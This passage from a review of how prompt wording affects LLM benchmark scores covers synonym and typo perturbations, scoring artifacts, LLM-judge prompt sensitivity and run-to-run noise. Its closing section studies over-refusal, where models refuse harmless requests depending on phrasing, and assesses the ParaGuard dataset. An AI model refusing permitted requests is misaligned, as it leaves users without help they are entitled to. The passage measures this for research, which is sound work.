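The results in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) are consistent with this. Among its paraphrases of factual questions, those that made a model fail were similar in length and grammatical complexity to those that did not.

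*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a thesis on training models to ignore phrasing, measures how much of this variation a fixed ranking of templates would explain. If one template were always best and another always worst, the gap between them on the whole dataset would equal the typical gap on a single question. In four fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a fixed ranking left an average of 54% of the single-question gap unexplained. The unexplained share ranged from 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates were bad for nearly every question, to over 70% on some other datasets. It was also lower in the larger models, at 66% for the smaller Qwen3 model and 41% for the larger one.

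Since no one can pick out the bad version beforehand, Cao and colleagues tried combining all 11. At each step, the program averaged the model's next-token probabilities across the versions. This gave Llama-2-70B-chat a win rate of 31.4%, slightly above its average and far above its score with the worst phrasing. But Llama-2-13B-chat fell from an average of 24.0% to 17.3%, and the method takes several times as much computation. Asking the models to improve the prompts lowered the averages of all three Llama models by 10 to 14 points.

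### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores*, from February 2026, separated two kinds of rewording that earlier work had mostly mixed. It tested 23 models, mainly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ranged from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion.

For the vocabulary changes, Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms throughout the test item. For the changes in sentence structure, a parser (a program that analyses grammar) identified the parts of each sentence and determined which of eight operations, such as moving a question word, the sentence allowed. Llama then carried out one of the allowed operations.

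The table gives the average loss over the 23 models. In SQuAD, models find answers in a passage, and the F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. AMEGA consists of clinical cases with open questions, and an LLM judge scores the answers against medical guidelines.

| Test | Scale | Loss from synonyms | Loss from new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, 0–100 | 7.72 | 1.64 |
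| SQuAD | F1, 0–100 | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Guideline score, 0–50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Synonyms lowered scores more on all three tests, but the difference is large only on MMLU. Every model that had originally scored above 60% on MMLU lost a similar amount, between 7.6 and 10.2 points. These very different models may share a weakness, or the synonyms may have made some of the questions faulty, since Llama also rewrote the answer options and changed Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to a "ladder of necessities".

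Because the losses were so even, the MMLU ranking barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98 after the synonym changes and 0.99 after the structural ones. The rankings on the other tests changed more, with tau between 0.87 and 0.93, even though the losses were smaller. On SQuAD, 20 of the 23 models had started with F1 scores between 83 and 95, so a small change could move a model past several others. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when the sentence structure changed.

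Larger models did not consistently lose less when words were replaced with synonyms. The correlation between a model's size (on a logarithmic scale) and the drop in its score was 0.84 on MMLU, so larger models lost more there, but it was −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA, where larger models lost less. The MMLU figure is partly a floor effect. Before any change, the smallest Gemma model scored 13.3% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing would give, so neither score could fall much. Among more capable models, size made little difference. Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 points and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 9.4.

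Changing the sentence structure can be more harmful than substituting synonyms. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge how well a robot's actions fulfil an instruction. On one measure of how much the judgements changed, GPT-5.1 scored 0.153 when synonyms replaced words in the instruction, 0.204 when the sentence structure changed and 0.300 when the instruction switched between describing an action and describing its goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgements changed less, but the three types of rewording ranked in the same order.

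### Brittlebench

Brittlebench (Romanou and colleagues, revised October 2026) tests rewording alongside other changes to the text, sorted into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing common words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at both ends of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal. In the last group, GPT-4o paraphrases the question by substituting synonyms, changing the sentence structure or rewriting it freely.

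The main experiment used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. It tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it did very little thinking before it answered.

Romanou and colleagues used both people and an LLM judge to check that the changes preserved meaning. The judge found five spoiled questions in 2,400. Three experts labelled 35 examples of each of the four riskiest word-level changes on each benchmark, and the judge's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. Three people rated the paraphrases separately on a five-point scale and gave 98% of them a 4 or a 5. Romanou and colleagues had mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to make sure that the raters used the whole scale.

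#### How much accuracy fell

The table shows the points of accuracy lost, averaged over the six benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
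| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each number is the loss from the worst change in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Claude's 6.49-point loss came from long runs of spaces between characters. Typing errors lowered its score by 4.28 points, and the average loss over the six word-level changes was 3.2 points. A larger group is also more likely to include a very harmful change, and there are six word-level changes but only three kinds of paraphrase.

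Paraphrase hardly affected Claude's score, which fell 0.08 points with synonyms and rose slightly with free paraphrase. The older Llama 3.1 models did 2 to 3 points better on most of the paraphrases than on the original questions. When the prompt included solved examples, however, the 70-billion-parameter version lost 3 to 4 points on the same paraphrases.

GPT-5's 5.66-point loss from paraphrase is harder to interpret. Apart from padding, every change to the text lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, and only typing errors and missing words lowered it by more than 5.7. Even adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude. Losses this similar suggest a cause common to the altered prompts rather than a particular difficulty with paraphrase. The estimate is also imprecise. When Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks, the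 loss from paraphrase had a 95% interval from 0.69 to 12.35 points, so a few benchmarks account for much of it.

Changes can also compound. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions altered by pairs of changes, and some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, far more than either change alone. The order of the two changes also affected the result.

On HumanEval, a code-writing test, word-level changes to the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Much of the drop came from the model copying those changes into its code. When words in the prompt were split in two, the model split variable names too, so its program failed to run even where the logic was right.

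#### Rankings

A single change to the prompts altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting even small changes. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's coefficient from 1 to 0.94. The average coefficient after free paraphrase was 0.89, about what two such swaps would give. Quotation marks and line breaks at the ends of the prompt disturbed the order more, with coefficients of 0.67 and 0.63. Under any paraphrase, a tester would usually have told the strong models from the weak ones, but could easily have ranked two close competitors in the wrong order.

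#### Dividing up the variance

Average losses can hide flips that cancel out, so Romanou and colleagues also measured how consistently each model answered each question. They split the variance of the results (1 or 0) in two:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here Y is the result, D is the question and P is the phrasing. The first part, the item part, measures how much questions differ in their success rates over all phrasings. The second, the phrasing part, measures how much the results for one question vary between phrasings, averaged over all questions.

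In the small table near the start, a model answers four questions correctly in 4, 4, 2 and 0 of their four phrasings. The success rates are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.625.

- The squared distances from the mean are 0.141, 0.141, 0.016 and 0.391. Their average, 0.172, is the item part.
- A question with success rate q has a variance of q(1 − q) between phrasings. This is 0.25 for the third question and zero for the others, so the phrasing part is 0.25/4 = 0.063.
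- The total is 0.234, and phrasing accounts for 0.063/0.234, or about 27%.

The split also detects the effect of phrasing in the earlier case, where each of four questions fails in a different phrasing and the spread is zero. All four questions have the same success rate, so phrasing accounts for all of the variance.

In Brittlebench, phrasing, which here includes typing errors and padding, accounted for more than 25% of the variance in results for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open models. It explained over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA and less on the other four benchmarks.

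These shares don't measure how often a model's answers flip. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right in every phrasing and the other two right in half the phrasings, phrasing accounts for about 50% of its variance. If a second model gets 50 questions right in every phrasing, 30 wrong in every phrasing and 20 right in half the phrasings, its share is only 21%, although ten times as many of its answers are unstable. The first model's share is high because its total variance is so small. Similarly, Romanou and colleagues suggest that where many models already do about equally well on a benchmark, sensitivity to the form of the text becomes the main difference between them.

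The share also depends on which prompt changes the tester includes, and milder typing errors than Brittlebench's would give lower figures. Because each prompt ran only once, the share is an upper bound on the effect of phrasing, except that it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

#### Reasoning step by step

Working through a problem before answering might help a model recover the meaning of a damaged question. Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typing errors, missing words and extra spaces. Without step-by-step reasoning, these changes lowered its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%, a loss of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a loss of 2.38. The benefit is statistically significant but small. (This analysis left out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer, so its accuracies aren't comparable with those behind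 the table.)

An LLM judge also rated the written reasoning slightly lower when the question contained errors. Higher-rated reasoning was associated with more correct answers. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when the errors haven't already disrupted it.

### Why free paraphrase does less damage

Brittlebench found large score losses from typing noise and small ones from paraphrase in every model except GPT-5. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* found large losses from replacing words with synonyms. Together, these results suggest that a model's score drops less when another model freely rewrites a question than when the question contains errors or forced substitutions.

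Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may really be more robust to freer changes of wording, or the rewriting may make questions easier, either because a language model standardises the wording or because models handle model-written text better. If the second explanation is right, a good score on machine-written paraphrases would be weak evidence of how well a model handles paraphrases by people, whose wording is more varied. Testing models on questions reworded by people could help decide between the two, but Brittlebench used only GPT-4o for the rewording.

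The results on synonyms complicate both explanations. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Llama-3.3-70B chose the synonyms itself and still lost 9.3 points on MMLU, so a preference for its own text did not prevent the drop. In Brittlebench, where GPT-4o chose the synonyms, Llama-3.3-70B lost an average of 0.83 points over six benchmarks that included MMLU. The effects of synonyms, new structure and free paraphrase in Brittlebench differed by little more than a point for any model. The size of the effect seems to depend more on how the replacement words are chosen, and whether they extend to the answer options, than on whether a study calls its changes "synonyms".

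Individual answers change more than these averages do. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fell by only 0.9 points under paraphrase, but its verdict changed on 13.9% of the questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.4 points, and its verdict changed on 19.1% of the questions.

### Models of 2026

The newest models in the largest studies are from 2025, but smaller tests on newer open models show similar results. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems with two kinds of light typing noise. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with simulated keyboard slips and to 56.9% with swapped letters. It was 84.0% with added filler words, so longer text does not explain the drops.

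Losses from paraphrasing are smaller or less certain. *Magenta* (2026) reworded the problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. K2-Horizon-375B's score fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's fell from 80.0% to 70.0%. The AIME has 30 problems, so the larger model lost one problem and the smaller model lost three.

In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026), small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models turned operators' requests into formal service targets. Rephrasing the requests lowered the F1 score in 14 of 16 set-ups, by up to 9.4 points. It had a larger effect on the rejection of invalid requests, which fell in 15 of the 16 set-ups, by up to 18.8 points. Solved examples in the prompt reduced most of these losses.

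Other recent tests measure choices or style instead of accuracy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 dilemmas about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and found no statistically reliable change in the choices of four models. *AlienBench* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash six wordings of an open-ended creative request and scored how unfamiliar the results were. GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 depending on the wording. Claude scored highest of the three under the original wording and lowest under two of the others. These shifts aren't errors, because a creative request has no correct response and a slight change of wording may call for a different kind of invention.

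No published test appears to measure how paraphrase affects the accuracy of the flagship models of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.5's loss of 0.38 points suggests that paraphrase may lower their average scores only slightly, though it could still change individual answers, as it did for GPT-4.1.

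## How much of the variance comes from the test and not the model

A score can change with the phrasing of a prompt even when the model handles both versions equally well. The scoring program may miss a right answer that comes in an unexpected form, and an LLM judge may become stricter when its instructions are reworded. Rewording a question may also change its meaning. Or the model may answer differently by chance, as it might if the tester sent the original prompt twice.

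### Scoring rules

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested four open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 templates, most of them written by GPT-4o. The templates changed the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of the answer, but not the questions.

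Hua and colleagues scored the open models on the three multiple-choice benchmarks both by log-likelihood and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the model's free-form answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

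The wording of the templates may be one reason. One template required replies in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this format will start with "I", so comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token means comparing four unlikely continuations.

Prompts without any instructions can cause the same problem. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten bare prompts with ten that stated the task and the possible answers. With the bare prompts, the answer labels often had such low probabilities that the choice between them was close to random. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.2% on MMLU with bare prompts (standard deviation 20.7 points) and 68.9% with instructions (standard deviation 0.7 points). On a news-sorting task, however, the versions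 without instruction tuning did worse when the prompts included instructions.

Letting the model write its answer doesn't solve the problem if the scoring program looks for exact words. When a program searched its text for a label, the same Llama model scored 14% on film reviews with bare prompts, although guessing would give about 50%. With instructions, it scored 91%.

A single bad template can account for most of the measured effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested three models on 200 MMLU questions, using four templates that all asked for a letter. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences between templates explained 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. A fifth template didn't ask for a letter, and many responses to it were cut off at the length limit. Counting those responses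 as wrong would have raised the templates' share of the variance to 70%.

Log-likelihood scoring is also sensitive to how the benchmark's writer phrased each answer option. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced each option's original log-likelihood with that of its most probable paraphrase. For a one-billion-parameter model on an easy science test, this raised the average log-likelihood by 1.79 for wrong options and 1.50 for right ones, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On a harder test in Spanish, right options gained slightly more than wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points.

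Better scoring also made Hua and colleagues' rankings more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates.

| Test | Log-likelihood, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

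The first two columns of figures are the fair comparison because they cover the same models. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation because they all scored higher than the open ones on ARC-Challenge, so they would rank highest with almost any template. Among the four open models, the ranking on GPQA still depended heavily on the template. The average correlation on GPQA was below 0.60, which is the value for four models when first swaps with second and third swaps with fourth.

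The improvement doesn't depend on using an LLM judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that simplified mathematical expressions before comparing them gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. But the MATH templates differed less than the others, mostly in headings such as "Problem" or "Task" and in the choice of solved examples.

Newer models don't explain the stability either. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, the standard deviation of its scores across templates was 14.1 points with rule-based scoring and 1.8 with the judge.

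### Flips behind a stable average

Hua and colleagues also had three people mark a sample of the answers. For each benchmark, they took 50 questions and one model's answers under all 12 templates, using Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini for the rest. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, ranging from 88% on SimpleQA to 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues took this as further evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the other 27% of the questions, including 48% of those from GPQA, were right under some templates and wrong under others.

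Average accuracy can stay very stable despite that many flips. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the sampled questions changed verdict at least once. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 860 have a fixed result and 140 each independently have a 50% chance of being answered correctly under each template. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25) = 5.9, or about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Gemma-2's actual standard deviation was 0.5 points.

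The 27% isn't the chance that a question flips when a user rewords the prompt once, because any of the 12 templates can differ from the rest. A question the model gets right 95% of the time, independently under each template, would have the same verdict under all 12 only 54% of the time. Some flips may also come from the marking. The three people agreed less about answers to NarrativeQA, a test on long stories, than about those to any other benchmark. A question the model always gets wrong also counts as stable, so a high share of stable questions on a hard test such as SimpleQA doesn't show that the model reliably knows the answers.

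Hua and colleagues reworded only the text around each question. Studies that reword the question itself still find losses when models write their answers freely. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* used open answers and an LLM judge in its clinical test, so a missing answer letter or unexpected format can't explain the results. Replacing words with synonyms still lowered the average score slightly, and the drop was statistically significant for nine of the 23 models.

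On the reading test in that study, synonyms lowered the score by an average of 4.2 points with exact matching, 3.4 with word overlap, and 1.8 with a measure that gave credit for similar meaning. Exact matching may therefore exaggerate the effect. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because a measure that gives partial credit for wrong answers will show a smaller drop in any case.

Romanou and colleagues also asked their models to write the letter of the answer, and typing errors still lowered the strongest models' accuracy by several points.

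### The judge's own instructions

Testers can also phrase an LLM judge's prompt in many ways. Hua and colleagues kept theirs essentially fixed, while Zhang (2026) varied it in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* The study collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 requests in HarmBench, a safety test, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every response under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm in the same way. They differed in whether they told the judge to assess the response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

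Since the responses never changed, the models that wrote them can't have caused the differences. Among judge prompts that differed only in wording, the largest gap in the share of responses judged harmful averaged 10.8 points over the six models. It was 2.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 20.1 for DeepSeek V3, the only model above 20. The judge rated 21.1% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful when its system prompt read "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and 35.1% when it read "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

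Nearly all of this variation came from copyright requests. The share of responses to them judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about some of these responses, such as a paraphrase of a protected text. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording gave the right verdicts. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, but whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked higher depended on the wording.

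The effect is smaller when people have checked that the instructions mean the same thing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded the safety policy that judges use to assess the actions of AI agents. Three people had to agree that each rewording kept the same prohibitions, exceptions and standard of proof, among other things. Weng and colleagues also subtracted the rate at which each judge's verdicts changed between identical runs, which left an effect of 1.1% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, about 3.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect beyond chance.

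The most harmful of these edits moved the policy's exceptions into a section at the front, which changed 9.1% of DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts beyond chance. Weng and colleagues also found that switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless edits as to meaningful ones.

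The effect also depends on what the judge has to decide. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings of the instructions. They compared agreement between the two wordings with agreement between two runs of the same wording. Rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was correct. The drop was smaller when judges chose between two passages or responses. Much of the difference comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the drop for coherence was 7.4 points. No person independently checked that the paired instructions were equivalent, so some of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning.

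Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task, since it only compared an answer with a key. Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with people's on the multiple-choice tests, though less well on NarrativeQA. Replacing it with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge changed little, except that the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers fell from 2.0 points to 0.5. So judge sensitivity probably doesn't undermine the multiple-choice results. It's a bigger problem for safety scores and quality ratings, which often have no key.

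The choice of judge model can matter more than prompt wording. Messing analysed verdicts by three judges on 141 responses from the AILuminate safety test. Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording had almost no effect common to all three judges, but its different effects on each judge accounted for 12.4%. This is consistent with Zhang's finding of large effects on a single judge.

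### Rewordings that change the question

A faulty rewording can lower a score even when the scoring is perfect. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* illustrates its method with an MMLU question that asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym changes turn the right answer, "Hierarchy of needs", into "Ladder of necessities". The other three options become "Equilibrium regulation", "Objective-establishing" and "Anticipation-benefit".

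The question tests whether the reader knows that Maslow's theory is called the "hierarchy of needs". Someone who has learned that name now has to recognise an invented substitute, and the three wrong options have lost their usual names too. By the usual standard the change preserves the meaning, because the right option is still the fourth. The model that did the rewriting had instructions to keep specialist terms but changed them.

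A model could still choose correctly by reasoning that a ladder has higher and lower steps, but the question is now different and probably harder. Tests that check only whether the correct option has stayed the same will miss this kind of change.

The study doesn't report how many questions have this problem, but the pattern of losses suggests that it matters. Synonyms lowered scores most on MMLU, where the rewriting also changed the answer options. In the reading test, the rewriting model had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and the loss was less than half as large. Changing the sentence structure, which mostly keeps technical names intact, did little harm on MMLU. The tests differ in other ways too, so these comparisons don't show how much of the MMLU loss comes from damaged questions. People could settle that by marking which rewritten questions still test the same knowledge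 and recalculating the loss on those alone.

### Repeated runs of one prompt

A model may answer a perfect paraphrase differently because its answers can vary between runs of the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two reasons why models on a provider's servers can show small differences between runs. The provider processes requests in batches, and some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

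Some models vary much more than others, even when they come from the same company. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts when it judged identical prompts again, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

Ignoring verdict changes that occur without any rewording can lead us to rank models' sensitivity to rewording incorrectly. In Weng and colleagues' study, rewording the policy changed about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts and about 4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. But GPT-5.4-mini also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when nothing was reworded, compared with 0.7% for Haiku. After subtracting these baseline rates, Haiku was the more sensitive of the two.

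The split of variance used in Brittlebench can show where run-to-run noise enters. Its phrasing part, for a single question, itself has two components:

variance within a question = Var_P(E_R[Y | P]) + E_P[Var_R(Y | P)]

Y and P again stand for the result and the phrasing, and R is the run. The first component measures how much the success rate differs between phrasings. The second measures how much results vary between runs of one phrasing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this kind of variance, averaged over questions, prediction variance. If a model gets a question right half the time however the tester phrases it, the first component is 0 and the second is 0.25. A tester who runs each phrasing only once can't separate the two components and may attribute all the variance to phrasing.

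The same reasoning applies to flips. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p under one phrasing and q under another. A single run of each gives different results with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p under one phrasing and q under another, and that runs are independent. One run of each phrasing will give different results with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same phrasing can also differ by chance, with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first phrasing and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two from the probability for different phrasings leaves (p − q)², which is the disagreement due to phrasing. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, the two phrasings give different results 42% of the time. Chance alone would produce 33%, so the change in phrasing adds 9 points.

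The squaring makes modest effects hard to detect. In this example, the success rate falls by 30 points, but the excess flip rate is only 9 points. Researchers who want to know how far accuracy drops on particular questions should therefore estimate p and q directly by running each phrasing many times.

Noise can also hide an effect of phrasing. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of factual statements in two ways. Through a direct connection, its verdicts agreed 100% of the time when they repeated the prompt and 95.6% when they reworded it. Through agent software that sent the items in batches, agreement fell to 91.0% and 90.0%. The gap shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0 because the judge became less consistent with itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the gap when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

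*ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran reasoning tests repeatedly and found that improving the prompt and the program that extracts answers corrected systematic errors but did not reduce the variation between runs.

### Which explanation fits which result

The scoring method best explains the very large changes caused by templates and layout. When Sclar and colleagues removed two colons, the effect was opposite under their two scoring methods, and most of Phi-4's losses on JSON were answers that the scoring program couldn't read. But scoring doesn't explain all the variation, since GPT-4.1's accuracy still varied a little across formats in Seleznyov and colleagues' tests.

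The changes in accuracy from moving the right answers to one letter are harder to attribute to the test. The options keep their meaning, the scoring rule stays the same, and the changes are too large to be random variation. This is a bias in the model, although log-likelihood scoring may make it look stronger than it would in written answers. But chance could explain most of the frontier models' few flips on the law school test.

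Synonyms plausibly caused much of the loss on MMLU by changing what the questions meant. That explanation is not plausible for the much smaller losses from paraphrase in Brittlebench, because people had checked those rewordings. Typing errors that swapped letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school mathematics by far more than chance could explain. Most of that loss comes from the model, unless the errors made many of the problems unreadable.

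The cause of verdict flips under paraphrase is least certain in newer models. Some of the flips that Faghih and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 would probably have occurred without any rewording. But chance doesn't explain all changes of this kind, because Zhang, Koyejo and Yang still found losses from nonsense words in GPT-5.5 after subtracting run-to-run noise. A similar correction for paraphrased questions would show how many of GPT-4.1's flips were due to the wording.

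## Refusals and other safety behaviour under rewording

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and to answer the rest. A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The second error is called over-refusal. Rewording a request can cause either error or prevent it.

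To measure these errors, a tester has to decide which responses count as refusals. Some testers search the text for stock phrases. Others use an LLM judge, whose verdicts can depend on the wording of its own instructions.

### Harmless requests

Most tests of over-refusal report a single number, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Like average accuracy, it doesn't show whether the same requests fail in every phrasing. If a test has six phrasings of each of 2,000 requests, a refusal rate of 5% could mean that the model refuses 100 requests in all six phrasings, or 600 requests in one phrasing each.

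Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a dataset called ParaGuard to tell such cases apart. They took 2,000 seed requests from three existing collections of harmless requests that look risky. For each seed they generated five variants by replacing words, changing the tone, making keywords milder or harsher, or rewriting the request. Each variant had to pass three automatic filters:

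- A small model converted the seed and the variant into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated, had to be at least 0.60.
- The overlap between the characters of the two texts could be at most 0.90, which removed trivial edits.
- A combined risk score from three safety classifiers had to lie between 0.30 and 0.70.

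Anonto and colleagues placed each of the roughly 10,700 resulting prompts inside a fixed safety instruction and ran them on nine models at temperature 0. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "can't" or "not allowed".

For every refused prompt, their program then found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. It scored each pair by how differently the model processed the two texts:

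confusion = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift measures the distance between the model's representations of the matching tokens. Probability shift measures how much the model's probabilities for those tokens differ. Perplexity contrast compares how improbable each whole prompt is under the model. The prompt's confusion index is the average over the five pairs, and the confusion rate is the share of refusals with an index of at least 0.75.

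| Model | Refusal rate | Mean confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |

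Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts (499 and 500), so their refusal rates are nearly equal. But 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as confused, compared with only 2 of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen refuses consistently, while for some groups of prompts a small change of wording triggers a refusal from Mistral.

Much of the contrast between the two models comes from the choice of cut-off. Their mean scores are fairly close, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and within each model the scores have a standard deviation of less than 0.04. A cut-off of 0.75 falls just above Mistral's mean and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, moving the cut-off to 0.80 would reduce Mistral's confusion rate from 41% to about 5%.

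The index also may not measure contradiction. It rises when the model processes two prompts differently, so a refused prompt can score highly because its accepted neighbours are worded quite differently. Those neighbours can come from any seed, so the score doesn't show whether the model accepted another version of the same request. Counting the seeds that have both accepted and refused versions would measure contradiction directly.

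A breakdown of Mistral 7B's refusals has a similar problem. Anonto and colleagues report a confusion rate of 28% for risky-looking paraphrases and around 60% for safe ones. However, one group of low-risk paraphrases with little word overlap had a rate of 27%, so the difference may reflect word overlap. It could also be chance, since these groups contain only about 10 to 30 refusals each.

The filters and labels also raise doubts. A similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose, because two requests about the same subject can reach it while asking for different things. Making a keyword harsher can also change what a reasonable reader takes the request to mean, and if it does, refusing only that version may not be a mistake.

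Searching for stock phrases can count a helpful answer as a refusal because it contains "you can't", or miss a polite refusal that contains none of the listed phrases. If 2% of Mistral 7B's helpful answers included a listed phrase, they would make up about two fifths of its apparent refusals. ParaGuard shows clearly why testers should look at refusals request by request, but it gives weaker evidence about which models are inconsistent.

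#### Changing one word

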